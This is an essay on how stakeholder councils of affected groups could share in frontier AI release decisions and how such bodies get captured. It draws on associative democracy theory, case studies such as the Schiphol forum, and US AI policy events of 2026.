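# Stakeholder bodies for frontier AI: how organised groups could share in decisions, and how such bodies are captured

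## Organised groups, public functions and frontier AI decisions

A stakeholder body is a standing council, board or committee whose members represent different interests in a decision. Governments have used such bodies for about a century, especially in labour and social policy, and usually fill the seats from organised groups such as unions, trade associations and consumer organisations. The largest decisions in artificial intelligence rest with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their decisions affect many people who have no control over them (the affected groups). A stakeholder body could give affected groups some authority over a developer's choices, but it could also be captured, meaning that the industry steers it towards industry interests despite its public duties. Enough older bodies have been captured that anyone designing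 a new one has to plan for the risk.

### Secondary associations and the work they can share

Political theorists call the groups that fill such seats secondary associations, meaning organised groups that stand between individuals and the state. Cohen and Rogers (1995), in *Associations and Democracy*, include unions, works councils (elected bodies of employees inside a firm), neighbourhood associations, parent-teacher organisations and environmental groups. These groups run themselves independently of the state, and they shape their members' interests as well as representing them. Union officers, for example, decide which pay claims to press and which to drop, and then have to persuade the members.

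Associations can take on four kinds of public function: setting standards, monitoring, helping to adjudicate and delivering services. The National Fire Protection Association, a private membership body, writes the American electrical code, which states then adopt as law. British unions appoint safety representatives, who have a legal right to inspect the workplace. In Germany's labour courts, lay judges from the union and employer sides sit with a professional judge. Belgian unions pay out unemployment benefit.

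Each function has a plausible counterpart in AI. An association might help write the test a model must pass, inspect a developer's safety work, hear complaints, or run an office that collects incident reports. A group may hold one of these functions without the others. For example, union representatives may inspect a factory without having helped write the rules they check it against.

### How states deal with organised groups

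Associative democracy is the proposal that the state share public functions with secondary associations and help under-organised interests to organise. The argument for it rests largely on groups' knowledge of their own problems. Baccaro (2005), in *Civil society meets the state*, breaks the programme into three steps. First, the state hands policy functions to associations close to the problem. It then brings the associations together in forums where they must give one another reasons, and appeals to self-interest alone carry no weight. Finally, the state takes on a new role, in which it sets basic goals and minimum standards, chooses which groups take part, makes them publish comparable data, and steps in when self-regulation fails.

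The British theorist Paul Hirst relied less on the state choosing groups and more on members choosing which group to join. In his summary of the doctrine, *Renewing democracy through associations* (openDemocracy, 2002), voluntary associations provide health care, education and welfare with public money, and people who dislike how one association treats them can move to another. Hirst counted the Netherlands among the countries that have long worked partly this way. Religious and other private associations run most Dutch schools, and the state pays for them.

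Corporatism is a narrower arrangement in which the state bargains with a few recognised umbrella associations, which moderate their demands in return for a share in policy. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter, whose 1974 definition most later writers start from, stressed that the state licenses these associations and grants each a monopoly on representing its category of members. Austria comes close to the pure type. Its law makes most employees members of a Chamber of Labour and nearly all businesses members of an Economic Chamber, and governments have for decades settled economic policy with the chambers and the union federation. Labour specialists call this kind of joint decision-making by government, employers and unions "tripartism". Writers on regulation use the same word for an arrangement in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party.

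An association may moderate its demands partly because its membership is broad. A group is called encompassing if it is broad enough to bear much of the harm its own demands cause. A union covering most of a country's workers, for example, has reason to worry about the prices that its wage claims push up. Baccaro, who takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, adds that a small group can also be encompassing if its membership resembles the wider population.

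Corporatist partners bargain, often using threats and side payments, and each side can accept a deal for its own reasons. Associative democrats hope for deliberation, in which the parties come to accept a solution for the same reasons. Baccaro doubts that the two models are so distinct in practice, since real groups mostly bargain and many working examples of associative democracy grew out of corporatist arrangements.

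Under pluralist lobbying, the state gives no group a formal seat in decisions. Any group may press its case on any official, and policy results from their combined pressure, as when the US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, lobby Congress on opposite sides of a labour bill. The result is fair only if every interest has a lobby, but poor people and scattered interests such as consumers organise less readily than producers do, so some lobbying goes unopposed.

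A multistakeholder forum brings the parties together, but usually not to make a decision. The Internet Governance Forum, which the United Nations has convened every year since 2006, gathers governments, companies, engineers and campaigners to discuss internet policy, but nobody has to act on their conclusions. The Advisory Forum under the European Union's AI Act goes further, with appointed members who give formal advice.

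A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) has real authority and a narrow membership. It is a private body, funded and partly governed by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for that industry, usually under a public agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel firms that break them. Its members are the firms, not the investors its rules protect. Several proposals would create a similar body for AI.

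Unlike all of these arrangements, which work through organisations, a citizens' assembly chooses its members by a lottery weighted so that together they resemble the population. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, with 99 such members and a judge as chair, considered the country's abortion law before the 2018 referendum. Members represent no organisation, and none can instruct or replace them, which makes lobbying harder. But an assembly has no wider membership and normally disbands after its report, so it is better suited to considering a question of principle than to monitoring a company for years.

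### Who makes the decisions about frontier AI

Seven decisions are at issue: whether to start a large training run, whether to release a model, what safeguards to give it, who gets access, what to disclose when something goes wrong, where to put data centres, and how fast to develop AI overall. The leading developers are American, so the situation in the United States in late 2026 matters most.

The developer alone decides when to start a training run, the long computation that produces a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the initial training of its latest model from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no specific incident prompted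 the delay, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if progress on safety fell short. Anthropic itself will judge that progress. No American law requires a developer to ask anyone's permission before it starts training.

Release is less clear-cut, because practice has diverged from the law. On paper, the developer decides. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, developers may voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before its wider release. The scheme covers models that cross a threshold on a classified benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that, under section three, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

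Within the month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". An export control order from the Commerce Department had already led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A White House official nonetheless denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

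The government finalised its voluntary testing framework in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By mid-October it had still not published the document, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system whose coverage outsiders could not determine. Developers also hold models back for their own reasons. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference because the model had failed alignment tests (Xataka, 2026, *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo*). Release is legally the company's decision, but in practice the company shares it with a few officials, on terms the public cannot read. Affected groups have no role in the decision, either in law or in practice.

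Access is a separate decision because a developer can release a model to some people and not others. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) describe a range from models whose existence may be known only to a select group of developers, through controlled online access, to models that anyone can download. Anthropic chose the early users of its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. Under the June order, federal agencies help to choose the trusted partners who get a model early. Wider access does not in itself give people a say in how AI is governed. Seger and colleagues distinguish democratising the use of AI from democratising its governance, and point out that a public with a share in governance might well vote to restrict use.

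Developers also choose their own safeguards, which can differ by customer. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, it said that trusted defenders would get the model without its cyber guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an oversight committee of the board. Each company picks its own auditor, who is the only outsider in the scheme. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of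 AI accord on Thursday* reports.

State law has taken part of the decision about disclosing incidents away from the companies. Tam explains in *United States*, an overview of the new rules, that a California statute has required large developers since January 2026 to report critical incidents to the state and publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly independent compliance audit from 2028. Developers decide for themselves what to tell the public beyond what such statutes cover.

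Data centres are the one case in which affected people already have a regular way to influence decisions. The company picks the site, but it generally needs zoning or building permission from a local government, and utilities and state regulators control the power supply. Residents can speak at hearings and vote out the officials.

The pace of development results from the separate decisions of rival companies watching one another and China, and nobody sets it. Amodei has called for an industry slowdown and for laws that block training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety improves alongside capability. He considers Anthropic's six-week delay a substantial concession, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, one company's restraint cannot slow overall development much.

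### Taking part and challenging

Standing is a recognised right to take part in a decision or challenge it. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, to mean the right to bring a court case.

A right to take part applies before a decision is made and may be a seat, a vote or a guaranteed hearing. Federal agencies gained something like it when the June order brought them into the choice of trusted partners. A right to challenge applies afterwards, through a complaint, an appeal or a lawsuit. One company sued the government after losing access to Anthropic's models when a government order cut them off in June 2026, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

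A lawsuit can change policy even when the person suing has no formal role in making it. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student who wanted to publish an encryption program online, sued over rules that required him to register as an arms dealer and get a government licence. A federal judge ruled that code is speech. According to SAN, that ruling pushed President Clinton to move most commercial encryption to a looser control list in November 1996.

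People can hold either right without the other. A council member who loses a vote may have no appeal, and a litigant who wins a case may learn nothing about the next model until it is out. Timing matters especially for AI, because once anyone can download a model, a successful challenge cannot get the copies back. The plaintiff of June 2026 was a customer objecting to a restriction. Someone who fears harm from a release but has not yet suffered any is in a much weaker position to sue.

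### The example council

To compare the design choices, suppose that a frontier developer wants to release a model with strong hacking abilities, like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which by April 2026 had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. A statute requires a stakeholder body, the example council, to review the release. The developer has proposed a date, a list of first customers and a set of safeguards. Security staff at a rural hospital, a community bank or a local water company could use the model to find the holes in their own systems, but an attacker could use it to find them first. Security firms want early access, while the volunteers who maintain free software fear they will receive more reports of flaws than they can fix. The statute does not yet settle who sits on the example council, how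 its members vote, or what they can do about the developer's proposal.

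## Whether to give organised groups a share of public power

The statute in the hypothetical example assumes that outside groups should help review the model's release. A legislature could instead give the job to an ordinary agency or to citizens chosen by lot. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers make the fullest case for using groups, and their argument has four premises. The first is that central agencies lack detailed knowledge of the problems they regulate. The second is that organised groups have that knowledge and can monitor what happens. The third is that law and policy shape what groups are like. The fourth is that the state can therefore build a system of groups that is less prone to faction, the pursuit of a group's own advantage at everyone else's expense.

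### The argument, premise by premise

Cohen and Rogers (1997), in *Can Egalitarianism Survive Internationalization?*, describe four situations in which an agency struggles. A problem may arise at too many scattered sites for inspectors to visit, as with workplace safety. The sites may differ so much that a single rule suits few of them. Conditions may change faster than officials can rewrite the rules. The remedy may need several departments and private bodies to work together, as with urban poverty.

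Associations can help because their members are already where problems occur. A factory's safety committee can notice a blocked fire exit the same day, whereas an inspector may not visit for years. Legislatures rely on similar help to oversee agencies, mostly waiting for aggrieved groups to complain. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire-alarm" oversight.

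The third premise matters most, because without it the state would have to work with whatever groups already existed. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright gives an example from Quebec in *Real Utopias*. In 1996 the province held a summit on employment and invited community movements as well as unions and employers. No single body represented cooperatives and non-profit enterprises, so the summit led to a new one, the Chantier de l'économie sociale. The different kinds of organisation elect its board through separate electoral colleges, so no single kind can fill it.

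If groups can change in this way, the state can encourage better ones. It can pay to organise people who have no group, favour broad groups over narrow ones, and seat them in forums where each has to persuade the others. Cohen and Rogers imagine a poorly funded community environmental group that receives public money in return for helping to design an early-warning system for pollution. Because the money pays for a public task, the group has less reason to lobby for a bigger grant. They also concede that the state can't create the groups it wants at will. They call associative democracy a strategy for reforming current practice, not a distinct political order, and they don't propose legislating how associations must behave.

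Paul Hirst relied more on people's freedom to choose among associations. Westall (2011) explains in *Revisiting Associative Democracy* that Hirst meant his scheme to add to representative government. The state would set framework rules, and a guaranteed minimum income would give individuals more power to choose. In the same collection, Stuart White objects that too much variety could damage equal opportunity and favour the wishes of parents or schools over children's rights.

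In Hirst's scheme, citizens protect themselves by leaving an association that serves them badly. The more basic difficulty for the example council is that leaving an association would not protect anyone from the effects of a released hacking model. A rural hospital faces the same attackers whichever association it joins. Hirst's scheme would suit a service, such as an office that helps small organisations after an attack, better than it suits the release decision.

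### Whether real groups have the qualities the argument needs

Baccaro thinks the claim that organised groups have superior knowledge should be checked case by case, and his fieldwork gives reason to doubt it. In 1995 South Africa set up a statutory council, NEDLAC, to review economic legislation. Three of its four chambers, covering subjects such as trade and public finance, were reserved for government, unions and employers. Community organisations could join only the fourth, on development. Around the same time, foreign donors moved their money from civil society to the new democratic government. Some community groups could no longer pay their telephone bills, let alone consult their members around the country. Groups need money to collect the knowledge that makes them useful, and the people with most at stake are often the least able to pay for it.

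Public funding is the usual answer to the problem of including poor groups, and Ireland provided it. Even so, the part of Irish social partnership that worked well was the old wage bargaining between government, unions, employers and farmers. Newer groups fought to join every discussion, including some where they had no clear competence, and their umbrella bodies brought long lists of demands because each member organisation had to get something. Baccaro thought it too early for a verdict on either country, but his findings suggest that funding gets poor groups into the talks and does much less to help them set priorities.

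A group's leaders may also ignore its members, even when those members are knowledgeable. Robert Michels argued in 1911, from his study of European socialist parties, that officials end up ruling every large organisation because they control its information and come to value their own positions. Cohen and Rogers would answer with rules on internal elections and debate. But the state often wants leaders who can hold their members to an unpopular deal.

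Wright lists three conditions for successful national bargaining: associations should cover much of the relevant population, have leaders who answer to members, and be able to punish members who break an agreement. Corporatist states have often secured this power to punish by making leaders less answerable to members. Near-compulsory membership and public money let leaders sign agreements that their members disliked.

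The conflict is less severe for a release review. A union that promises wage restraint has to deliver its members' compliance, but a hospital association on the example council would mainly supply knowledge and give or withhold its agreement. It needs honest reporting from its members more than it needs power over them. The statute could therefore insist on internal democracy without losing much. (How to test whether a group speaks for the people it claims to represent is a separate problem.)

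The American political scientist Theodore Lowi attacked the fourth premise in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He argued that Congress passed vague statutes and left agencies to settle their meaning by bargaining with whichever groups were best organised. He called this "interest-group liberalism". One of his main examples was farm policy, because committees elected by farmers helped to run the federal farm programmes. On this view, a stakeholder body gives official standing to the bargaining he objected to. Lowi wanted legislators to write clear standards into law and agencies to apply them through formal procedures.

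Cohen and Rogers accept much of the diagnosis, but they think better groups and public forums can address the problem. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that very specific statutes may be full of factional trades, since lobbyists work on legislatures too. Lowi is persuasive about vague mandates, and a statute that told the example council only to "balance the interests" would invite the bargaining he described. But his remedy of specific statutes is harder to apply to a technology whose abilities change between a bill's drafting and its passage. A legislature could draw on both views by setting the goal itself and leaving the council to work out what that goal requires for a particular model. The goal might be, for instance, that essential services must have time to repair known flaws before a wide release.

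### What the groups would do in the room

Associative democrats hope that groups seated together will deliberate, but Baccaro's Irish evidence shows that this can fail even when the groups share a goal. Almost everyone he interviewed wanted more publicly supported childcare, and the unions and community groups both gave good reasons for it. But the unions wanted tax deductions, while the community groups wanted lump-sum payments because the people they represented had little taxable income. The talks ended in stalemate over who would gain most.

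Baccaro suggests a more modest aim. He borrows from labour relations the distinction between distributive bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and integrative bargaining, in which the parties tell each other what they actually need and look for exchanges. Integrative bargaining works best when the parties negotiate several issues at once, because each can give way on what it cares about least.

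The proposal before the example council is of that kind. Suppose the developer cares most about its launch date, the hospital about having several weeks to repair its systems, and the volunteer maintainers about how many flaw reports they receive each day. The developer might keep its date for general release, give defenders the model earlier, and pay people to sort the reports before they reach the volunteers. If the council could vote only yes or no, its members could not make any of these trades.

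Somebody then has to divide the costs, and people who have spoken frankly about their needs are easy to exploit. If the hospital has admitted it could manage with three weeks, it won't get five. Baccaro's remedy is to agree in advance that an outside party or a vote will settle such disputes.

### Why powerful members would stay

Wolfgang Streeck, a German sociologist, raised a more damaging objection in his commentary on Cohen and Rogers. Weak groups have a reason to join a forum because it gives them recognition and a hearing, but a powerful group that already gets its way can only lose influence by agreeing to share decisions. Streeck concluded that a fair arrangement may require an "effective prohibition on voluntary self-exclusion", and he doubted that states could enforce one against organisations able to move abroad.

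The Omgevingsraad Schiphol, the forum on Amsterdam's main airport, illustrates the danger. It brought together the airport, airlines, regional and local governments and nearby residents to discuss flight capacity, noise and air pollution. In March 2016 the government asked it for advice on a new system of standards and enforcement. Its chair sent the minister his reply almost three years later (Alders 2019). The talks had repeatedly deadlocked, partly because the most powerful members were also negotiating with the infrastructure ministry outside the forum.

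When some members of a forum can also negotiate separately with the government, everyone has less reason to make concessions in the forum. An airline has little reason to give up night flights if it may get better terms from the ministry the following week. Residents, who can't negotiate separately, learn that an agreement in the forum settles nothing, and they stop making concessions too. A forum can decline in this way even if nobody formally leaves.

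Outside negotiation was only one cause. Van Geel (2019), in *Schiphol Vernieuwd Verbinden*, an evaluation he wrote as acting chair, said everyone had gradually dropped out because of the focus on how much the airport could grow. It is hard to trade flights for quiet when the only question is how many more flights to allow. The case therefore supports both Streeck and Baccaro's point about single-issue bargaining, and the record is not enough to separate the two effects.

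The Dutch government's repair was a regulation in the Staatscourant (2023), the official gazette, that set up a new council and separated public participation from cooperation between governments. Schiphol's *What do you think of the MRS* (2023) describes this council as a statutory advisory body whose advice may contain several points of view side by side. That ended the search for consensus and the prospect of a binding deal. In June 2024 a member of parliament proposed a new aviation table for residents, regional authorities, the airport, airlines and the ministry, and parliament agreed. When the council commented on a draft decree on the airport's traffic, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) replied that it would weigh the points carefully.

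Governments bypass forums too. In 1996, South Africa adopted its main economic strategy without taking it to NEDLAC. Any rule against side deals therefore has to bind officials as well as companies.

There are two main replies to Streeck. One is to offer powerful members something they can't get alone. In Milwaukee in the 1990s, metalworking employers hesitated to train workers whom a rival might then hire away. A partnership of unions, employers and technical colleges agreed common skill standards, and most of the employers took part. This evidence comes from a sympathetic researcher linked to the project, and Rogers directed the institute that started it, but the employers' motive for joining is easy to believe.

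The other reply is to attach serious consequences to refusal. Wright describes American councils that planned development in the habitats of endangered species. In his model, a council of conservationists, landowners and officials writes the local rules, and if it fails to agree, a blanket ban on development applies, which gives developers a strong reason to negotiate. In practice, councils worked where strong environmental groups already existed, but elsewhere some were shams that developers controlled. A harsh default can get a powerful party to negotiate, but it doesn't give the other parties the strength to bargain with it.

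### Which premises hold for frontier AI

The claim that agencies lack knowledge is only partly true of frontier AI. Cohen and Rogers had thousands of workplaces in mind, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, and a modest inspectorate could visit them all. A government can also hire people with the necessary skills, as Britain did when it set up its AI Security Institute to test advanced models. But people use the models and suffer the attacks at many scattered sites. A government tester may know exactly how well a model finds flaws and not know that a rural hospital can't take its scanners offline to install a repair. Organised groups can therefore tell an agency much more about consequences than about the model itself.

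Monitoring is a bigger problem. People who live near Schiphol can hear the aircraft, but outsiders could not tell whether an AI developer had removed a safeguard for a favoured customer. Only the developer's own staff can monitor it from inside, as a factory safety committee does. Outside groups can watch for damage, but they cannot check whether the developer kept its promises unless the law gives them access to its records.

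The premise that policy can change groups is the most plausible. Hospitals, community banks and water utilities already have associations that could fill seats, while volunteer maintainers and the people whose records an attacker might steal are much less organised. Public money could help them organise, but this would take time, and a new model may arrive every few months. In its early years, a council would therefore depend heavily on the groups that were already organised.

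Cross-border effects weaken the hope of a less factional system. An American council could represent every affected sector in the United States and still have no member who loses anything when an attacker uses the model on a hospital in Kenya. Future people are also left out. Baccaro observes that no set of groups can represent them, which is one reason associative democrats want members to argue about the common good and not just bargain. Participants in the seminar behind Westall's collection similarly complained that Hirst wrote little about the future or the wider public interest.

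Mobile capital strengthens Streeck's objection, since a developer can threaten to move research or investment abroad. Cohen and Rogers note that such threats work even when a company is bluffing, because the government doesn't know the company's plans. They answer that good local institutions, such as training systems, give companies reasons to stay. For AI, a legislature can act more directly by requiring the review for any model sold in its market, wherever the company trained it. A developer that moved would still need the review to reach American customers. The requirement wouldn't stop a foreign company from publishing a comparable model for anyone to download, and the example council would have to judge how much protection a delay could still provide.

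When a student raised the power of transnational firms, Wright replied in notes for *Sociology 292. Envisioning Real Utopias* that such firms also put pressure on ordinary legislatures. He said the useful question is therefore whether associations make a democracy better or worse at resisting them.

### An agency or a citizens' assembly instead

An ordinary agency has several advantages. Elected politicians can direct it and replace its head, courts can check its decisions against a statute, and voters know whom to blame. Its staff can hold security clearances, which avoids much of the difficulty of handling secret information. The current American arrangement, in which officials privately influence who gets a model, is a poor example of such an agency, because a proper one would apply published criteria and give reasons. The weakness of an agency is that it hears most from those with the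 resources to keep talking to it, which in this field means the developers.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in AI governance. He would rather make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Participation is a way to meet a demand for legitimacy, he argues, and developing AI does not generally create that demand. He adds that new participatory schemes duplicate current governance and take time and money in ways that create new injustices. They can also be morally short-sighted, because the public has blind spots, and he thinks they are the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that motivate them.

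Some of his objections apply to the example council more than others. The objection about legitimacy is strongest for ordinary products, which people can decline to buy. A hacking model imposes risks on people who never chose it, and societies usually treat such risks as a public matter. The council would not duplicate an existing role for affected groups, because they currently have none in release decisions. The objection about resources is much harder to dismiss, since the South African groups could not keep up with their telephone bills. Working through associations spares individuals from attending many meetings, but it shifts the burden to organisations that may be no better able to bear it. The objection about short-sightedness also holds, because a national council could easily ignore foreigners.

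A citizens' assembly avoids the problem of self-interested organisations. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen residents to propose a new electoral system, because sitting politicians would have favoured rules that helped them. The members spent alternate weekends learning about electoral systems, held public hearings over the summer, and proposed that voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. More than 57 per cent of voters backed the proposal in a 2005 referendum, but it needed 60 per cent. According to the analysis Wright reports, voters who knew about the assembly strongly supported the proposal, and many others had never learned enough about it.

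The experiment shows that ordinary people can master a technical subject when they have most of a year and one question to answer. A release review might allow only a few weeks, and each new model would need its own review. An assembly could sensibly decide how much risk to essential services a society should accept in exchange for better defensive tools, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether a particular water company has had time to repair its pumps.

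### When a stakeholder body is worth building

A stakeholder body is worth having only if its members know things that an agency could not easily learn by hiring experts or sending out a questionnaire. Members of the example council would need practical knowledge of who will be exposed and how long repairs take. If the dispute were only about whether the developer had measured the model's abilities correctly, an agency with good testers would do better.

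The decision also has to cover more than one issue, such as dates, customers and safeguards, so that members can trade concessions instead of mostly fighting over a yes or no. Questions of principle should go to the legislature before the council meets, with or without an assembly's advice.

Most importantly, the developer must not be able to get a better deal by going around the council. Officials would have to refuse private negotiations on any matter before the council, or publish them and bring the result back for discussion, and a failure to agree would have to leave the developer worse off. The consequence of failing to agree needs to be chosen carefully, because delaying a release also keeps the tool from defenders, and a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. If the White House could still settle terms with the company privately, the example council would probably end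 up like the Schiphol forum.

Lastly, at least some of the weaker groups need to be functioning before the council makes its first decision, with money for staff and for consulting their members. If they aren't, a legislature would do better to give the review to an agency under a clear statute, fund the missing groups to submit evidence and complaints, and consider giving them seats once they can participate effectively. Starting with an empty or dominated council is worse than waiting, because the developer could claim public consent without having had to persuade the public.

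## Deciding who is affected and who may speak for them

A legislature that sets up the example council has to decide which groups belong on it. Political theorists often start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and credit the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw how far it might reach. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

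### People a decision affects and people it binds

The philosopher Robert Goodin identified a deeper difficulty in 2007, which Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains with a simple case. Suppose one option would affect only A and the other only B. If only the people actually affected may vote, nobody knows who they are until the vote is over. The obvious solution is to let both vote, since both have something at stake, but the same rule would give a vote to everyone whom any available option might affect. Because any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, Goodin accepted that, in principle, "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything". He admitted that this was impractical and proposed looking for the closest workable approximation.

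The example council faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An early release and a delay would harm different organisations, so the legislature has to list the likely losers under each realistic option, including delay.

Lagerspetz doubts that Goodin's ideal can guide anyone further than that. If a worldwide vote is impractical, a national vote isn't necessarily the next best thing, because the reasons against the first may also count against the second. He also thinks a vote can include too many people. If a thousand people have something at stake and a million others may vote too, the thousand lose control of their own affairs. Goodin argued that uninterested voters would vote at random and cancel one another out, but Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on prejudices and trivial interests. His reply is especially strong for a small council, where a few members with little at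 stake could settle the outcome.

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a rule binds. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature too. The principle suits criminal law and taxation, but it suits a model release badly. A release decision binds the developer, and perhaps the customers who accept its terms, but not the hospital. Applied strictly, the principle would give the company a say and leave out most of the people who bear the risk.

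The all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a decision, does not reliably produce a small electorate. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism abroad, as Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, so their laws already purport to bind people all over the world. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one.

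Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects both as general rules. A rejected suitor cares deeply about whom someone marries but has no right to vote on it. Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide, and thinks effects on people usually matter more to the second question. Decision-makers can have a duty to consider someone's interests without having to give that person a say.

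This distinction makes the example council's task manageable, because its statute can give seats to a few groups and require the council to answer in writing for its effects on the others. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "democratic tripwire", a warning that someone with important interests at stake has no influence. Used this way, the principle helps a legislature find people who have been left out, but the legislature must still judge which of them need a seat.

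### What AI and data laws say about representation

Legislators have already written this kind of participation into law, mostly in weak forms. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) surveys American and European examples. Some laws refer to civil society organisations, some to "impacted groups", and some specifically to marginalised communities. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation directs organisations that assess high-risk data processing to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Official guidance suggests a survey could be enough.

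Seattle's law is more specific. At least five of the seven members of the city's surveillance technology working group must represent organisations that serve communities historically subject to disproportionate surveillance. Such a rule works when a technology affects identifiable communities in one city. But an AI model that can hack could harm people who have no neighbourhood or trade in common, and the next model may put different people at risk.

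Kaminski and Malgieri found that almost none of the laws explain what it means to represent a group. Most only encourage consultation, and the pair knew of none that requires a company or agency to adopt what the groups recommend. Vague wording leaves the choice of representatives largely to whoever runs the consultation, which may be the company itself. If the government defines representation instead, communities lose some of their freedom to choose for themselves.

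Proposals for stronger bodies have the same gap. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving stakeholder groups binding powers over high-risk AI, including vetoes, but acknowledge that their methods for identifying and legitimising community representatives are unclear. A veto makes this gap much more serious, because a badly chosen representative could block a decision in the name of people who never agreed to that.

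### Mapping and ranking the groups

Selecting stakeholder groups should start with identifying who could be harmed or benefit, before any organisation applies for a seat. If it starts with applicants, the list will contain groups that already have an office and a lobbyist. Complaint records have a similar bias. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a study by the French data protection authority, which found that people who complained to such authorities were mostly well-educated men with good incomes and social position.

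For the example council, a first map might look like this.

| Group | Main risk from an early release | Main risk from a delay | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Attackers shut down systems that patients need | Security staff wait longer for a tool that finds holes | Trade associations and some government help |
| Volunteer software maintainers | More flaw reports than they can handle | Flaws in their code stay hidden from them | Very little |
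| Small businesses | Theft and lost trading days | Suppliers find and repair flaws later | Insurance and suppliers' support, for some |
| Workers at organisations under attack | Emergency shifts and stolen payroll records | The same, if attackers find the holes first | Employment law and, for some, a union |
| Users abroad | The same attacks, often with less help afterwards | Later access to repairs | Governments with no say over the release |

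The next step is to rank the groups. Kaminski and Malgieri describe proposals to prioritise groups by the severity and likelihood of the impact, taking people's vulnerabilities into account. They also describe a "power map" from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which plots how much a project affects each group against how much influence the group has over it. A third criterion follows from the map, which is whether a group lacks other protection. Among groups that face a serious risk, those that can already sue, strike or contact a minister directly need a seat less than those that can do none of these.

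Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A threshold based on such interests would let the council set aside trivial effects first and compare only the serious ones. Multiplying severity by likelihood and seating the groups with the highest scores would be a mistake, because the probabilities are guesses and many minor losses can mask a small chance of deaths in the total.

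On this approach hospitals come first, because an attack can interrupt treatment. Maintainers come next because, although their own losses are smaller, they have almost no other protection and everyone else depends on how quickly they can repair their code. Users abroad face losses as severe as those of American users and have less protection, which strengthens their claim. Small businesses also have a good claim, though individual losses vary widely. Workers are the hardest to place because their interests overlap with their employers' but diverge sharply when someone has to work through the night installing repairs. Unions could give evidence about this work without a permanent seat, unless the council's remit grew to include effects on jobs.

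The developer shouldn't list the affected groups alone, since it has an interest in keeping the list short. An agency could publish a draft and invite anyone missing from it to object. Kaminski and Malgieri report similar advice from two campaigning organisations, which recommend a preliminary assessment to identify groups at risk, followed by continued checks for who is still missing.

### Testing an organisation's claim to speak

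Each serious claim shown on the map belongs to a group of people, so an organisation has to show that it can speak for them. The legislature can ask whether the organisation's members authorised it to speak, whether they control its decisions, how much of the group it includes, who funds it, and whether members can recall their representative.

A group that speaks for its members needs their authorisation on the subject at hand. The National Federation of Independent Business, an American lobby for small firms, ballots its members on policy questions, which is good evidence that they have authorised it to speak on those questions. The ballots are little evidence of what members think about the release date of a hacking model, so the federation would need to ask them about that.

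An association's breadth depends on who sets its positions as well as on how many members it has. A hospital association may include most of the country's hospitals and still take its positions from big hospital systems with their own security teams. The council would want to see small rural hospitals on the committee that instructs the delegate. Kaminski and Malgieri raise a related worry about relying on the most privileged members of a disadvantaged group. No hospital association should count as speaking for patients on disclosure, because patients want to know about a breach quickly, while a hospital may prefer to keep it quiet.

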